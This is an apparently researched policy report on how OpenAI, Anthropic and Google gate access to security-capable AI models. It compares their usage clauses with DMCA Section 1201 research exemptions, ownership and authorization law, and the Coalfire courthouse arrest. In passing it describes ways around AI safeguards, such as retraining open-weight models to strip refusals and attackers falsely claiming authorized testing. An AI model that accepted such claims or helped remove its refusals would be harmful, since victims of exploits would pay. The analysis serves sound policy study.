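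OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security and is meant for authorized attack testing and vulnerability research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. With Blue, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0%, barely more than the 1.5% it completed with ordinary safeguards.

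In August OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals. According to its current help page, OpenAI now restricts Red to approved businesses and a few individuals granted exceptions. Individuals aged 18 or older can apply for Blue, but Blue alone reduces refusals only on earlier models, not on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Since September OpenAI has also required individual participants to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

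Participants may test systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. OpenAI, like Anthropic, limits ordinary approval to internal use. Firms that want to use the models for clients can apply to a separate partner program, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until the user or an administrator turns it on for a request. A user who turns it on in effect claims that the request is authorized security work. OpenAI can record that claim but not whether it is true.

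### Two wordings of the Cyber Abuse Policy

OpenAI has published two different definitions of what participants are forbidden to do. The Daybreak help page defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and includes dual-use activities "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The same words appeared in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the help page under the program's old name.

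The phrases about authorization closely parallel the CFAA's two access offenses. This does not prove that OpenAI borrowed them, since it does not cite the statute and security professionals commonly talk about permission in these terms. OpenAI's wording can also cover more conduct. Since *Van Buren*, a person exceeds authorized access under the CFAA only by entering a part of the computer that is closed to him. OpenAI's phrase has no such limit, so it can cover a tester who stays on the agreed servers but keeps going a week after the agreed dates, or uses a method that the client ruled out. Because malicious intent is enough by itself, an employee who has every permission but means to sell what he finds also commits cyber abuse.

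The other definition is in the participant addendum, the contract that OpenAI attached to the application form for businesses joining Trusted Access for Cyber. It lists acts such as exploitation, credential theft, social engineering, evasion and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). A normal penetration test involves several of these, so whether it is allowed depends on an exception. The exception covers defensive, educational and research uses and authorized testing, provided that the activity does not enable real-world harm, "target live systems without authorization" or give "actionable assistance for abuse".

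The word "live" helps researchers because it suggests that they don't need anyone's permission to test a copy of a program on their own machines, much as the copyright exemption lets them work on devices they bought. The condition about actionable assistance is more of a problem, because anyone who gets hold of a working exploit can act on it. On a strict reading, the condition would rule out much of the research that the exception otherwise allows.

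OpenAI can't apply either definition from the text of a request alone. The help page's definition depends on the user's intent and permission, which OpenAI can't see. The addendum names acts that are often recognizable in a request, but its exception also depends on intent and permission.

### What a business customer signs

The addendum also makes inaccurate answers a breach of contract. It was written for Trusted Access for Cyber, and the Daybreak help page does not mention it, so newer customers may have different terms. Under the version on OpenAI's form, the customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects" and promises to report any material change. Giving a false answer is a material breach, and so is failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer is out of date. The employee who submits the form states only that the answers are accurate to the best of their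 knowledge after careful inquiry.

A customer's application to OpenAI resembles the declaration in a petition to renew a copyright exemption. But no opponent can see the application and contradict it, so OpenAI has to find any false statements itself.

Under the addendum's indemnity, the customer must cover OpenAI's liability and legal fees if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party has to be compensated. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The customer is responsible for all activity under its credentials, so it may have to pay even if they were stolen. The indemnity doesn't apply to government bodies that can't legally agree to it. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund.

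A bank that agrees to this indemnity has a lot to lose, so its promises are more believable. The indemnity hardly deters a criminal with a shell company, who has nothing to pay with. It may well deter a two-person testing firm, which would be accepting unlimited liability for what somebody else could do with a stolen key.

### Google's partners and downloadable models

In July 2026 Google restricted its security model to governments and trusted partners without publishing how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google gave some criteria when it launched the Fairwind Program on September 2. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, writes that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure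 and makers of widely used technology, and reports more than 650 partners.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an organization's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and the page lists no way for individuals to apply. A partner may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track what those employees do, and can't share or resell the access. Partners may carry out dual-use tasks, such as reverse engineering and authorized attack simulations, for defensive and academic research purposes.

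All of these arrangements require the model to run on computers that the provider or its cloud partners control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Some developers attach a list of forbidden uses to the license, while others use standard open-source licenses, which have no such list. Once a user has downloaded the model, the developer has no account to close and no record of requests to review. Training the model to refuse certain requests may slow some users down, but a skilled user can often remove the refusals with further training.

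A license with forbidden uses then works rather like Section 1201, since users judge their own compliance unless someone sues. But a developer will seldom learn that its model wrote a particular exploit, whereas a manufacturer can read a published paper about its broken lock. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can see their requests and set its own usage policy.

OpenAI predicted in February that many capable security models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. As those models improve, a refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI will do less to stop a thief, who can use another model. The administrator can also switch models if her employer lets her.

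### The clauses compared

The table compares the providers' published clauses with the main criteria in the legal definitions. Google's column covers only the Fairwind page. Its partners also agree to specific terms, which may cover some of the criteria that the page leaves out.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Systems the user owns or operates | Systems the user owns or operates | No clause |
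| Authorization | The owner's authorization, or the scope of a bounty program or disclosure policy | Explicit authorization to test or analyze | Attack simulations must be "authorized"; no rule on who authorizes them |
| Purpose | Applicants describe their work; no stated malicious intent | Lawful, defensive work; no malicious intent | Defensive or academic research |
| Harm | Bans on specific acts, such as denial of service; no general duty to test carefully | The addendum rules out uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" | No clause |
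| Disclosure | Allowed, but no duty to report flaws | Allowed, but no duty to report flaws | No clause |
| Left out | A duty to disclose, and a general standard of care | A duty to disclose | Ownership, harm and disclosure |

OpenAI's addendum is stricter about harm than the law is. A careful researcher can keep the copyright exemption even if something breaks, but the addendum prohibits testing that "may" cause disruption. Almost any test of a working system could do that, so a literal reading would rule out a lot of authorized work.

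None of the three providers has adopted the legal condition that researchers use their findings primarily to promote security. Instead, they ask about the user's purpose beforehand. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published in April, says the company hopes participants will "share what they discover", but does not require it.

The providers do require one thing that the legal definitions don't, which is that users secure their access to the model. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, devices under the organization's control, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins. Access to a model is easy to steal, so a provider that has checked a user's passport still needs some assurance that the same person is using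 the account. The copyright regulation has no similar conditions because a researcher's skill can't be stolen by guessing a password. Anthropic can check some of these conditions in its own systems, and it turns off participating workspaces that don't meet the requirements, but it has to take the organization's word about background checks.

### The dispute over access by identity

OpenAI has presented identity checks as a way to give more defenders access. In its April announcement, it said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use" and would rely on clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that later that month OpenAI argued against reserving such models for a small group of approved partners. A hobbyist can pass a check that only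 confirms identity as easily as a bank's head of security can.

Critics have focused on who is excluded. In April, XBOW (2026), which sells automated penetration testing and so has a commercial interest, called restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview a "private club". At the time, Anthropic had given the model only to selected organizations. XBOW argued that small businesses and regional hospitals lose out, while the restricted capability soon leaks or appears elsewhere. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), by June organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and more than 200 companies and governments had it.

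The membership figures don't settle the argument. Of the 17 participants that OpenAI named in April, eight were banks or investment firms and most of the others were large technology companies. But companies like to advertise famous customers, and OpenAI also gave credits to smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* later counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, but it doesn't report how many were individuals. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a single case, from before the October tiers, in which Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher in the morning and the program approved them, under their own name, that afternoon.

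The published rules are better evidence, and they support the critics mainly on the more advanced work. Individuals can get into the first tier at Anthropic or OpenAI fairly easily, but neither company lets them apply for the next one, however good they are. Someone who has spent ten years finding flaws in routers can't get Red Team Access under her own name, but a junior tester can get it if an approved firm adds him to its team. Anthropic will consider even a firm with two certified testers and a year in business. The copyright exemption, by contrast, treats amateurs and professionals alike.

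Some of the criteria also leave more room for judgment than OpenAI's April statement suggests, and an honest applicant could fail to meet them. OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favors people whose work is already well known. In an October version of its program page, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment in which an organization operates and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

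It is sensible to prefer organizations for the riskiest work because they can screen their staff, control their devices and pay for damage, and their clients can sue them. But that doesn't justify ignoring an individual's record altogether. When a testing firm applies to Anthropic, a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name is enough evidence of its standing. Individuals earn the same credits in the same public catalog, where Anthropic could check them just as easily.

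## Why does the law ask who owns the device, and can a provider check?

The copyright exemption requires a "lawfully acquired device or machine" unless the system's owner has given permission. This condition works fairly well in copyright law because it limits whom a test can hurt and a court can look at the receipt afterwards. AI providers also let users test systems they own, but providers can rarely check who owns a device. Even if they could, they would learn little about how dangerous an exploit is.

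### The device list of 2015

In 2015 researchers proposed exemptions for software in general, for vehicles and for implanted medical devices, and the Register considered the three together. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 recommendation, most of the evidence for the general exemption concerned products that people buy for themselves. A witness from Rapid7 described a children's Wi-Fi voicemail device that let strangers read stored information and leave messages. Others wanted to study smoke alarms, security cameras and voting machines. Charlie Miller, a car security researcher, testified that colleagues avoided the field because they feared Section 1201.

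Manufacturers answered that researchers could simply work with them. General Motors said that carmakers already hired outside testers, and that nobody had identified a real car stolen or attacked through such a flaw. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, said he often couldn't work with a company because it may want the right to block publication, and his university didn't let him accept grants on those terms.

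The manufacturers' other arguments were about safety. John Deere predicted that buyers of used vehicles would worry about what the last owner had done to the software. AdvaMed warned that tampering could make networked implants malfunction and kill patients. BSA, a software trade group, pointed out that an exemption for all software would extend to nuclear power plants.

The Copyright Office also invited three safety agencies to comment, and all three had reservations. The Department of Transportation feared that researchers might not appreciate the dangers of their work, or how long it takes to repair cars already on the road. It thought limits on publishing the findings might be enough. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the Office to reject the vehicle exemption because altered engine software could undo progress under the Clean Air Act. The Food and Drug Administration raised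 concerns about the devices it regulates. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the one agency with a formal role in the rulemaking, supported a broad exemption.

The resulting exemption was a compromise that covered devices designed mainly for individual consumers (including voting machines), motorized land vehicles, and implantable medical devices with their home monitors. A medical device qualified only if no patient was using it or would use it later. Researchers could start on voting machines at once but had to wait twelve months for everything else, so that the agencies could adjust their own rules. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* noted that the delay left only two years of use, because exemptions last three years.

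The Register limited the list mainly because of gaps in the evidence. Bellovin and his colleagues had mentioned power plants and air traffic control in their petition, but their later filings concentrated on consumer products. Nobody had explained how the ban hindered research on critical systems, or why researchers couldn't do that research with permission. It was also unclear whether the list covered some devices. Rapid7 wondered whether it included routers and printers made for both homes and offices, devices in which researchers regularly found flaws.

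### Why the Office dropped the list

In the next rulemaking, Felten and Halderman, who had found the flaws in Sony BMG's CDs, asked the U.S. Copyright Office to remove both the device list and the words "lawfully acquired". They and other petitioners supplied the missing evidence with examples of other systems, including building controls, traffic signals, toll systems, aircraft electronics and industrial firewalls. These systems had the same kinds of digital lock as consumer products, according to the Office's 2018 recommendation.

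BSA asked again why researchers couldn't get permission from the copyright owner. In response, Halderman testified that some local governments had wanted independent tests of their voting systems but had either been refused permission or not asked because they expected a refusal. The Justice Department's computer crime specialists also supported a wider exemption, writing that flaws in industrial servers and network equipment may endanger the public more than flaws in consumer goods.

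Experience with the first exemption helped too. A newspaper had credited it with letting hackers examine voting machines at the 2017 DEF CON conference, and nobody opposed renewing that part. The Office had meanwhile decided that other agencies should not rely on copyright law to fill gaps in their own safety rules. None of the three agencies that had objected in 2015 commented this time.

The Acting Register therefore recommended dropping the list. She explained that her predecessor had adopted it because the evidence was thin, not because software in general was too broad a class. The original categories reflected what researchers had documented by 2015, so a provider that allowed work on consumer devices but not on industrial ones would be copying a distinction that the Office later gave up.

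The words "lawfully acquired" stayed. Felten and Halderman had worried that if a buyer resold equipment to a researcher despite a contract forbidding resale, the manufacturer might argue that the researcher had acquired it unlawfully. The Acting Register replied that no such dispute had come up, and that the phrase requires only that "the acquisition not be in violation of law". Theft disqualifies a researcher, but a restrictive contract does not, and she does not have to own the device or its software. The Acting Register's reason for the requirement was that software makers would lose sales if researchers took copies instead of buying them.

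Nobody can take home a building's heating controls, so for systems of this kind the 2018 rule requires the owner's or operator's permission instead.

### What researchers have used the exemption for

The renewal petitions are the main public record of how researchers use the exemption. On August 24, 2026, Blaze and Bellovin, two of the researchers who had proposed the exemption in 2015, asked the Office to renew it for the 2027 cycle. Their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* mostly describes the Voting Village, an annual event at DEF CON where participants take voting systems apart. Participants have found vulnerabilities, and written exploits for them, in several systems that American election officials were using at the time. The event has also produced talks, reports and defenses against the new attacks.

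The petition suggests that the exemption has not stopped legal threats. In the past three years copyright holders have threatened to sue one of the two professors over his research on voting software. Blaze and Bellovin also know of software makers that threatened journalists for reporting on security research. They don't say which laws these companies cited, so it is hard to tell whether the companies were ignoring the exemption or relying on laws it doesn't cover.

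The petition's factual account comes with a declaration under penalty of perjury, and its authors know the field well. But it describes one area of research in detail and does not count projects elsewhere. It is stronger evidence that researchers need the exemption than that their work is safe. The best evidence of safety is that manufacturers who had predicted serious harm in 2015 did not object to the exemption's renewal in 2024. Even that is weak evidence, because a company whose product criminals have attacked may never learn whether the attackers got the idea from a researcher.

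### What ownership protects

When Congress wrote the permanent exception for security testing, a committee report compared it to testing a door lock. A shopper may test a lock in the store with the store's consent, or buy it and test it at home in any way she likes. She may not test a lock installed on someone else's door without that person's consent.

The comparison shows why ownership matters for safety. Someone who breaks her own lock leaves her neighbors as safe as before. If the student's exploit crashes the server on her desk, she loses an afternoon, but nobody else loses data. She also has a reason to be careful, because anything she breaks is her own. Ownership is a rough sign that a test puts few other people at risk, which is harder to judge directly.

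An AI provider has much less reason to care about the Acting Register's economic argument. The web server in the student's request may well be free software, and an exploit for it wouldn't cost the maker a sale. The provider is concerned with the risk to other people, and the door lock is often a poor comparison for that risk.

### Where ownership fails

Cloud services are the clearest case. When a company uses an online payroll service, the software runs on computers that the service owns or rents, and those computers also hold other customers' records. Unlike someone testing a lock she owns, the company needs permission to test the system because it belongs to others.

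It can be hard to say who owns a copy of licensed software, even when the copy is on the user's own machine. Federal appeals courts disagree about this, so the same copy might belong to its user in New York but not in California. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit weighed several facts, such as whether the user had paid a substantial price, kept the copy on his own property and could destroy it whenever he wished. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a user is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright owner calls the deal a license, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable limits on use.

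A car can contain both software that the driver owns and software that the driver only licenses. In 2015 the Register thought that drivers probably owned the programs that run the engine and brakes, but perhaps not those for entertainment and wireless services, which came with written licenses. Yet researchers had already found flaws in the entertainment and wireless systems, and those flaws affected the whole vehicle. If the exemption had required ownership of the software, it might have excluded the programs that most needed testing. It avoids this problem because what matters is how the researcher got the device, not who owns the software. A usage policy limited to systems "you own" would have a similar problem with leased cars and rented routers. Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoid it by also allowing tests on systems that the user operates.

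Research on a device can affect its previous and later owners. A used laptop may still hold its last owner's letters, and a device that a researcher has altered may go to a buyer who doesn't know about the changes. The 2015 rule addressed the risk to later users of medical devices by excluding any device that a patient would use later. The 2018 rule removed that condition along with the device list, leaving only the general duty to avoid harm.

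Voting machines are an awkward case because their makers sell them to state and local governments and say they only license the software. A researcher who has one probably bought it used and may not own its software. Research on voting machines, the best-documented use of the exemption, therefore depends on the Acting Register's generous reading of "lawfully acquired".

The most serious problem is that a flaw in one unit usually exists in every unit of the same model and version. Miller testified about research on a car's Bluetooth and cellular systems that let researchers send commands to a vulnerable vehicle anywhere in the country and lock its brakes. The researchers could have worked only on a car they had bought, and a criminal who learned the method could still have endangered every other owner of that model.

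Repairs may not remove this risk quickly. General Motors told the Office that many owners ignore recalls. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, said that publishing a flaw in an implant could endanger patients for as long as 15 years, the possible remaining life of the device. Both opposed the exemption, and their arguments are more about publication than testing. But an AI model that writes an exploit has already produced something dangerous, whatever machine the user means to try it on. The student's server may run the same version as thousands of others, and her exploit would work on all of them.

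### What a provider can see

A provider sees different things depending on how the user works. If she uploads source code, the model can read all of it, but the code doesn't show whether she wrote it, works for the company that did, downloaded it from a public project or stole it. A copyright notice may name a company, but employees and contractors also handle such code, and a thief can delete the notice. If the model recognizes a well-known open-source project, ownership hardly matters because the license lets anyone study the code.

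Firmware, the software built into a device, is even weaker evidence of who owns the device. Manufacturers send it out in updates, so someone can have a complete copy without having the device. In the 2015 rulemaking, the Software Freedom Conservancy, which wanted to let people modify smart televisions, explained that a manufacturer's update contained all of the television's firmware, though in encrypted form. A user who uploads a heart monitor's firmware may own the monitor or may only have found the file.

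When a model runs commands for the user, the provider can also see the target's network address. Some addresses are reserved for private networks, including many that begin with 192.168, and another range refers to the machine on which the command runs. These addresses don't prove that the user owns the target, even though a stranger on the internet can't normally reach them. Homes and companies use the same private addresses, so an intruder who has already entered a company's network would see addresses just like those in the student's bedroom. He can also set up a tunnel that sends a command apparently aimed at his own machine to someone else's.

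A provider can observe more when the user links the model to an online code repository through an account that can change the code. This shows that somebody has trusted the account holder with the code, or that the user has stolen the account. The access doesn't show who owns the code, because most professional programmers work on code that belongs to their employers.

The provider could instead ask for a receipt or vehicle registration as evidence of ownership, but people often have no receipt for second-hand goods, and forging one is easy. The provider would also have to link the document to the machine under test, which it can't do if the user runs the exploit elsewhere. License terms are no easier to check. A maker may publish its standard license, but a large customer may have signed a different contract that the provider has never seen.

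The larger problem is that even valid proof of ownership doesn't show what the owner intends. A thief who wants to break into ten thousand cameras can buy one and send the provider a genuine receipt, and a provider that relied on ownership alone would help him. The exemption still wouldn't protect him, because its other conditions concern his purpose and his use of the findings.

### Isolation instead of ownership

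A provider could ask whether the target is cut off from everyone else, which it can observe directly if it supplies the target. For example, it could create a temporary virtual machine, block all outside connections and install the vulnerable version of the web server. The model would write the exploit and run it there, while the provider recorded every command and any attempt to connect elsewhere. The student could then run her test without having to say who owns the target.

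Isolation has an advantage over ownership because it directly affects how risky the test is. If the machine holds only the program and made-up records, nobody else's data is at stake, and a crash affects nobody else because nobody else relies on the machine. Leased computers and second-hand devices raise no difficulty, since the test doesn't use the user's own hardware. The idea should also be acceptable to researchers, who agreed in 2015 that nobody should test cars, implants or critical infrastructure while people were relying on them.

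Evidence that a machine is isolated is weaker when the machine belongs to the user. The model can test the isolation by trying to reach an outside address, but the user controls the machine and can make the attempt fail, or reconnect the machine later. A provider that accepts the user's description of the set-up is taking the user's word for it, just as it would for ownership.

Even a perfectly isolated test does not prevent someone from using the exploit elsewhere afterwards. A thief could perfect his program on the isolated machine without alerting a victim, then use it on real servers. The provider can reduce this danger by keeping the exploit inside the machine and giving the user only the result, such as whether the flaw can be exploited and how to fix it. That would probably be enough for someone deciding whether to update her software, but not for a researcher who needs a working demonstration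 to convince a skeptical manufacturer, or a student who wants to learn how exploits work.

Isolation also doesn't protect the owner of stolen code. A thief can load a company's secret source code into the virtual machine as easily as a free web server, and a model that finds a flaw in that code helps him attack the company's customers. If he also loads a copied database, the people in it lose privacy even though no command leaves the machine.

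Many products can't be run in a virtual machine, so isolation suits research on programs that anyone can obtain much better than research on physical devices and online services. Software can imitate some of a car's computers or a pacemaker's radio, but the flaw may depend on timing, wiring or signals that the imitation lacks. Cloud services are even harder to isolate, because outsiders seldom have a copy of the software to install.

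It also fails to help two of the people who might ask for the web-server exploit. The consultant's client has paid for a test of its real systems, including the mistakes its staff made in setting them up, and a clean copy of the server wouldn't have those mistakes. The administrator has to check servers that are in use and probably belong to her employer. Her request is legitimate because her employer has put her in charge of them, and neither a receipt nor an isolated copy would show that.

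## Who can authorize a test, and how would a provider know?

The administrator and the consultant both want to test systems that belong to someone else, so their requests are legitimate only if the right person has agreed. Copyright law has relied on that kind of agreement since 1998. But the person who agrees may lack the authority to do so, and a provider usually hears only from the person who claims to have permission.

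### Permission under Section 1201(j)

The permanent exception for security testing, Section 1201(j) of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, covers only people who access a computer "with the authorization of the owner or operator". That permission has to come from whoever owns or runs the computer, not from the company that wrote its software. Under this law, a county that runs its own voting system can authorize a researcher even if the system's maker would refuse.

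Researchers found the exception hard to use, partly because they needed permission before they began and owners could refuse. Permission alone was not enough. The statutory factors favor researchers who share their findings only with the owner or developer, so a researcher takes a risk if she warns the public about a flaw that affects thousands of other buyers. A court weighs these factors case by case, so she can't tell beforehand how much a conference talk would count against her. She also loses the exception if the test breaks any other law.

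Congress was less strict about encryption research. Under Section 1201(g), a researcher who has lawfully obtained an encrypted work must make a good-faith effort to get authorization before breaking the encryption, but she can go ahead if the publisher refuses or never answers. Congress probably demanded more for computers because an experiment on a purchased disc can't interrupt anybody's business. A usage policy could borrow the encryption rule for software on a user's own machine, but a provider could hardly accept an unanswered email as permission to attack a hospital's network.

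Unlike the temporary exemption, Section 1201(j) also lets people develop and distribute technical means for the sole purpose of authorized security testing. A provider whose model wrote a lock-breaking program for such a test might rely on this, but only if the test was authorized, and the provider may not know whether it was. The tool must also not otherwise violate the statute's ban on trafficking, so it is unclear how much the permission allows.

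### Systems that nobody can take home

In 2018, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting researchers test a device with permission from its owner or operator, as an alternative to acquiring it. The Office took the wording about owners and operators from Section 1201(j). Researchers had testified that they already asked the owner before testing something like a building's control system.

Felten and Halderman described internet-wide scans, a kind of research for which nobody could get permission. The researcher makes a few harmless connection attempts to each of a vast number of public computers. The Office made no allowance for these scans because it was unclear whether such a connection gets past a digital lock. AI providers face the same problem when a user asks an agent to count the servers on the internet that run a vulnerable version of a program. The user has no permission from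 the servers' owners, but the connections would do them little or no harm. A policy that requires authorization for all testing would forbid the scan.

Websites raised a different problem. HackerOne worried that researchers could never lawfully acquire the machines that websites run on. The Register replied in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2021 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2021) that they didn't have to, because a researcher with "authorized access to the website" meets the condition. That wording is loose, since every customer of an online payroll service has authorized access to it but few have permission to test it. The regulation requires the research itself to be authorized, so a careful researcher would follow the stricter reading. A provider should be just as careful when a user offers a working login as evidence of authorization, since it may show only that the owner lets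 the user in for ordinary purposes.

### The clause on "any applicable law"

The 2015 and 2018 exemptions protected a researcher only if breaking the lock did "not violate any applicable law", including the CFAA. Suppose a researcher broke the lock on a smart speaker and in doing so recorded a few seconds of a visitor's conversation, in breach of a state wiretapping law. Besides facing the penalty under that law, she would also have lost the copyright exemption, so the speaker's manufacturer could have sued her under Section 1201 even though the recording did the company no harm.

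Felten and Halderman asked the Office to remove the condition in 2018. They pointed out that courts disagreed about the meaning of the CFAA, which made the exemption uncertain too. Trade groups replied that the uncertainty came from the other laws. They argued that if the CFAA already forbade a test, Section 1201 was not what prevented it. Congress had also put the same condition into Section 1201(j).

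The computer crime section of the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) took a middle position in a June 2018 letter. It wrote that the copyright statute was "ill-suited" to protecting elections or road safety, and that other laws would apply whatever the exemption contained. It would not have objected to dropping only the words "any applicable law". But it wanted to keep the reference to the CFAA, because researchers might otherwise think that an exemption from the copyright statute also exempted them from the CFAA. The Acting Register kept the entire condition.

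By 2021 the condition's critics had a better proposal from Rapid7, which suggested replacing it with a warning that other laws still applied. This addressed the Department's fear of misleading people. Halderman also gave some new evidence of harm, testifying that a junior colleague had been discouraged from a project because of possible legal violations that could trigger liability under Section 1201. He and other supporters listed the laws researchers might have to check, including privacy statutes, tax law and the contract law of every state, and said that universities couldn't afford lawyers for all of them.

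The computer crime section then changed its position, accepting that a warning would work as well as the condition. It thought the condition deterred useful research for two reasons. A researcher could face heavy liability under Section 1201 for a minor or accidental breach of another law that carried a much lower penalty. The condition also covered foreign laws, some of them obscure or at odds with American standards. This answered the trade groups' argument from 2018, because the complaint was now that Section 1201 greatly increased the punishment, rather than that it banned the research. The U.S. Copyright Office gave the section's views "considerable weight" and adopted the warning. Rapid7 later wrote that the effort would probably have failed without the Department's support.

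Anthropic and OpenAI still require security work to be lawful. No company wants to promise help with a crime, but this requirement does little to help a provider decide on a request. Whether someone may lawfully run an exploit against a server depends mainly on whether the owner agreed, so the provider has to settle authorization first. After that, the requirement mostly brings in laws unrelated to the safety of the test. A model can't determine whether a consultant abroad holds a license that local law requires, or whether the student's lease forbids her to run a server at home.

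Providers could copy the 2021 solution by making authorization and careful conduct the conditions for getting help and warning users that other laws still apply. A separate rule could let them close the account of anyone who uses a model for a serious crime. The old wording probably does less damage in a usage policy than it did in copyright law, because a user who fails the condition loses a service rather than facing statutory damages. Still, an honest researcher can't be sure she meets the condition, and a provider that dislikes her work could look for a trivial breach.

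### The courthouse in Iowa

Early on September 11, 2019, an alarm went off at the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa, and sheriff's deputies found two men waiting for them. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for the security firm Coalfire Labs, which the state's court administration had hired to test its buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity, their contract allowed them to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms.

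The men showed the deputies a letter that described the job and gave the phone numbers of state employees who could confirm it. The deputies reached some of these people and seemed satisfied, until Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. The men had opened a locked door by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack, and Leonard considered this forcing it. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for a physical break-in. The men spent nearly a day in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020.

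The letter was genuine, but the state's authority to permit a test of this building was doubtful. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said that the state owned some things and the county owned others, and that his company hadn't known this. Court officials also disputed the scope of the test, saying they had not expected it to take place outside business hours.

The phrase "owner or operator" would not have resolved this, because the county could claim to own the courthouse and the state could claim to operate the court inside it. Control over computers is often split in the same way. A company may run its server on rented hardware, and a hospital may use a scanner that the manufacturer maintains remotely. McAndrew said testers would typically accept a list of network addresses from a client's chief security officer, and he wondered when a lawyer should review it.

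The deputies had done much of what a careful AI provider might do. They read the document, called the contacts and got contradictory answers. Nobody had told them about the test in advance, because the client wanted to keep it from local police. Secrecy makes a test more realistic, but many of the people who might be asked to confirm the test have never heard of it. A provider that called a client's help desk to check on the consultant could reach one of these people, and the call might spoil the test.

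DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, as Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* notes. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that they signed a settlement on January 21, 2026, in which they dropped the case and the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms their work was authorized. It surely helps their reputations, but it isn't a court ruling, so it doesn't decide whether the state could let testers into a county building at night.

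Diaz also complains that the state's Judicial Branch tried to distance itself from the men once they were in trouble. He is not neutral, but his complaint is consistent with the contact telling the deputies that he didn't think the men had permission. Someone who authorizes a test may later have reasons to play down that authorization, so a detailed record made before the test is better evidence than a phone call during it.

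### Evidence of authorization

A provider could ask for several kinds of evidence before it helps with a test. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | How a false claim gets through | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's statement | That the user made the claim | The user types a sentence | Almost none |
| Attestation with liability | That someone accepts the consequences of a false claim | A stolen identity, or a signer with nothing to lose | Legal risk, perhaps even for an honest mistake |
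| Signed scope document | Which systems, methods and dates the signer agreed to | A forgery, or a signer without authority | Delay, and exposure of a client's confidential plans |
| Public bug bounty scope | That the owner invites outsiders to test certain systems | The invitation is real, but the user ignores its conditions | Little, if the owner has a program |
| Technical proof of control | That the user can change something on or about the target | A stolen account, or an employee who exceeds his authority | Minutes or weeks, depending on who controls the settings |

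A bare statement of authorization has some use, because the provider can keep it as a record and the model can compare it with the rest of the conversation. Someone who claims to run a server but has to ask which company it belongs to is probably lying. But a competent liar avoids such mistakes. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had falsely claimed to be doing authorized testing.

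An attestation, like the warranties that OpenAI's business customers sign, deters only people with something to lose, and it doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. DeMercurio and Wynn could have honestly sworn that they had permission to enter the courthouse, and the sheriff would probably still have arrested them.

A signed scope document is more informative, but the provider seldom knows what the client's signature looks like. An electronic signature may show only that somebody with access to an email account clicked a button. The provider can call the client, but it should look up the number itself, since a forger could list an accomplice's number in the document. Consultants often can't share the document because it describes the client's systems and a confidentiality agreement covers it. The document is most useful when the model runs the test, because the provider can then check each command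 against the listed addresses and dates, and so confine even a forger to the systems named in it.

Owners publish the scope of a public bug bounty themselves, so the provider can read it without relying on the user. Many are available. HackerOne told the U.S. Copyright Office in the 2021 rulemaking that it had worked with more than 1,700 customer programs. Such a page is hard to forge, but a thief doesn't need to forge one, because the invitation is open to him too. However, HackerOne's standard safe harbor authorizes good-faith security research, so whether a particular user is authorized depends on his intentions and his care. A provider that looks up the owner's permission therefore still has to judge the user's good faith.

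A provider can still learn from the published scope which systems an owner is willing to have tested, and often which methods are off limits. But it shouldn't treat every other system as forbidden, because many organizations have no program and others run private ones that only invited testers can see.

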